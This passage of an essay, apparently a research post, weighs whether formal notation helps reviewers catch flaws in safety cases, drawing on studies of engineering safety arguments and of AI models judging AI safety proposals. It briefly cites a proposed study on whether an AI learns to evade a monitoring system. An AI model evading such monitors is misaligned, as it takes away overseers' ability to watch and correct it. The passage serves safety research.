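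This is fairly close to the idea that a formula attracts its own kind of objection. A critic who sees U = u − μR may search for values that make the AI misbehave and forget to ask whether a real system would maximize U at all. But people answering short problems in a survey are very different from researchers who spend weeks on a proposal. The calculations about shutdown buttons and impact penalties also weren't mindless, since many of them revealed real faults in the equations.

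### Mistakes in real safety cases

Engineers have been writing arguments that systems are safe for longer than AI researchers have, and the safety case for AI debate borrows its format from them. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) examined three real safety cases. One supported a plan to let aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them. Another argued that a layer of clay in Switzerland could safely hold radioactive waste for at least ten million years. The third was a preliminary study for managing all of Europe's airspace as one system.

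Two of the researchers independently read each argument and marked any faulty reasoning, then agreed on a final list. The last column counts a flaw once if both found it.

| Safety case | What they reviewed | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Final list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft separation | 9 pages of diagrams | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste | 22 pages of prose | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | 2 pages of diagrams | 10 | 8 | 14 |

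The diagrams consist of boxes of ordinary English, with arrows from each claim to its support. In the aircraft separation case, four boxes supported the claim that there was enough evidence that the flight crews' training had a valid design. Three of them contained only statements that someone had specified parts of the training, which doesn't show that the design is valid. The argument in the whole-airspace case was that the airspace would be safe because each region was safe, but it left out what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next.

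The prose argument had by far the fewest flaws on its list, and both reviewers found it the most convincing. It may have been the best argument, or diagrams may make flaws easier to see because an arrow shows which evidence is supposed to support which claim. The study can't distinguish these explanations, since the three cases had different subjects and the two with diagrams were preliminary.

The reviewers also found different flaws, and only four of the 29 in the aircraft separation case appear on both lists. Much of the difference arose because reviewer A stopped marking a recurring weak inference after the first few times, while reviewer B marked it every time. But each reviewer also flagged two ambiguous or misleading passages in that case, and none of them were the same. Since two people looking for ambiguity can disagree this much, one colleague finding no problems in a prose proposal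 is weak evidence that it has none.

### Would formal notation have helped?

Some engineers have proposed writing safety cases in formal logic so that a computer can check them. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015) reviewed 20 papers that proposed this. Six claimed or implied that computer checking would justify more confidence in an argument, but none of the 20 provided substantial evidence of any benefit.

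Graydon distinguishes formal fallacies, which are mistakes in an argument's structure, from informal ones, which depend on what the words mean. A formal fallacy remains even if you replace the words with meaningless symbols, and a computer can catch it. An example is "if it is raining, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it is raining." To illustrate an informal fallacy, Graydon wrote a short program with the premises that banks are next to rivers and that the Desert Bank is a bank. The program deduced that the Desert Bank is next to a river. This conclusion follows from the premises, but the program could not detect that "bank" had two meanings.

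Greenwell and colleagues found 45 flaws, which Graydon lists under seven headings. None of the seven is strictly formal. They include evidence that doesn't support the claim, missing evidence and ambiguous language. In the airspace case, a computer would accept the rule "if every region is safe, the whole airspace is safe" like any other premise.

Formal notation might still have helped the human reviewers. An author who has to write that rule down as a separate premise may notice that it is doubtful, and a reviewer can hardly miss it. Graydon accepts that formalizing an argument might force its author to state such rules, but points out that stating them doesn't show they are true. John Rushby, whose proposals are among the 20, argued that computers could check the logic and leave experts free to judge the rest. He had seen theorem provers find subtle flaws in his own proofs. Graydon replies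 that reviewers can't judge premises in isolation. For example, a measurement of a program's running time may look fine until a reviewer sees that the argument applies it to a computer that can interrupt the program.

Fawcett and Higginson's worry that mathematics loses readers also applies to safety cases. Managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors all use them, and many of these people never learned formal logic. Some industrial partners of one research group saw no use in its formal arguments and wanted to go straight to the informal ones. Graydon warns that formal notation could make systems less safe if the misunderstandings it causes outnumber the mistakes the computer catches.

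Graydon wrote that it "remains unknown" whether human reviewers tend to overlook formal fallacies, and he suggested experiments to find out. In one, some volunteers would look for both formal and informal fallacies in an argument, while others would look only for informal ones. The researchers would record how long each group took and how many formal fallacies went unnoticed. In another, people from different professions would read the same argument in formal and informal versions, and the researchers would compare their speed and comprehension.

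Graydon's skepticism applies well to the AI debate safety case, which is also a tree of claims in English, but less well to a utility function, which isn't an argument. In a small example, a computer can calculate which outcome the function ranks highest without using the meanings of any words. This calculation is enough to reveal an exploit like the neglected brakes, although people still have to recognize the result as bad.

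### Judging research on AI safety

In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested how well AI models can judge ideas in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for short research projects. One would measure whether an AI gets better at evading a monitoring system after seeing side effects such as delays. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then chose 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both and had scored them at least two points apart.

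They estimated that other researchers agreed with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 did only slightly better than chance. The other models fell within that range, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%.

These results are not evidence about how mathematics affects scrutiny, because every proposal followed the same short prose template. Baig and colleagues had models compare the proposals on importance, tractability and novelty, but not on formality or precision. The task also differed from looking for a counterexample, because the researchers chose which project they would rather see someone carry out, and a project can be a poor choice without containing a mistake.

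The disagreements between the researchers are more informative. Baig and colleagues had an AI model sort 129 of them by cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 6%, both had found the text confusing. Nearly a quarter therefore came from trouble understanding the proposals, although these were under 300 words long and the researchers worked in the field. Haste may explain part of this. A commenter on the forum post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, which the commenter thought was too little for a considered opinion.

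The models were also sensitive to presentation. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one by up to 25 percentage points on average. On the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question, hiding that question raised the accuracy of five leading models by an average of 17 points. The models had been giving too much weight to how well each proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Anyone who asked a model to review a formal and a prose version of one proposal would need to keep differences like these from distorting the comparison.

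Researchers could test safety proposals directly by adapting Graydon's design. They would take a proposal with a known flaw, write it once as a formula and once in prose with the same assumptions about the AI, and give each critic only one version. They would record who gave up, who found the flaw, and what else the critics objected to. However, some flaws exist in only one version. Harms's English definition doesn't contain the minus sign that ruined his formula, so no prose version could test whether readers would have noticed it. The neglected brakes would be a better choice because that flaw appears in both the 2015 equation and the story about Bob.
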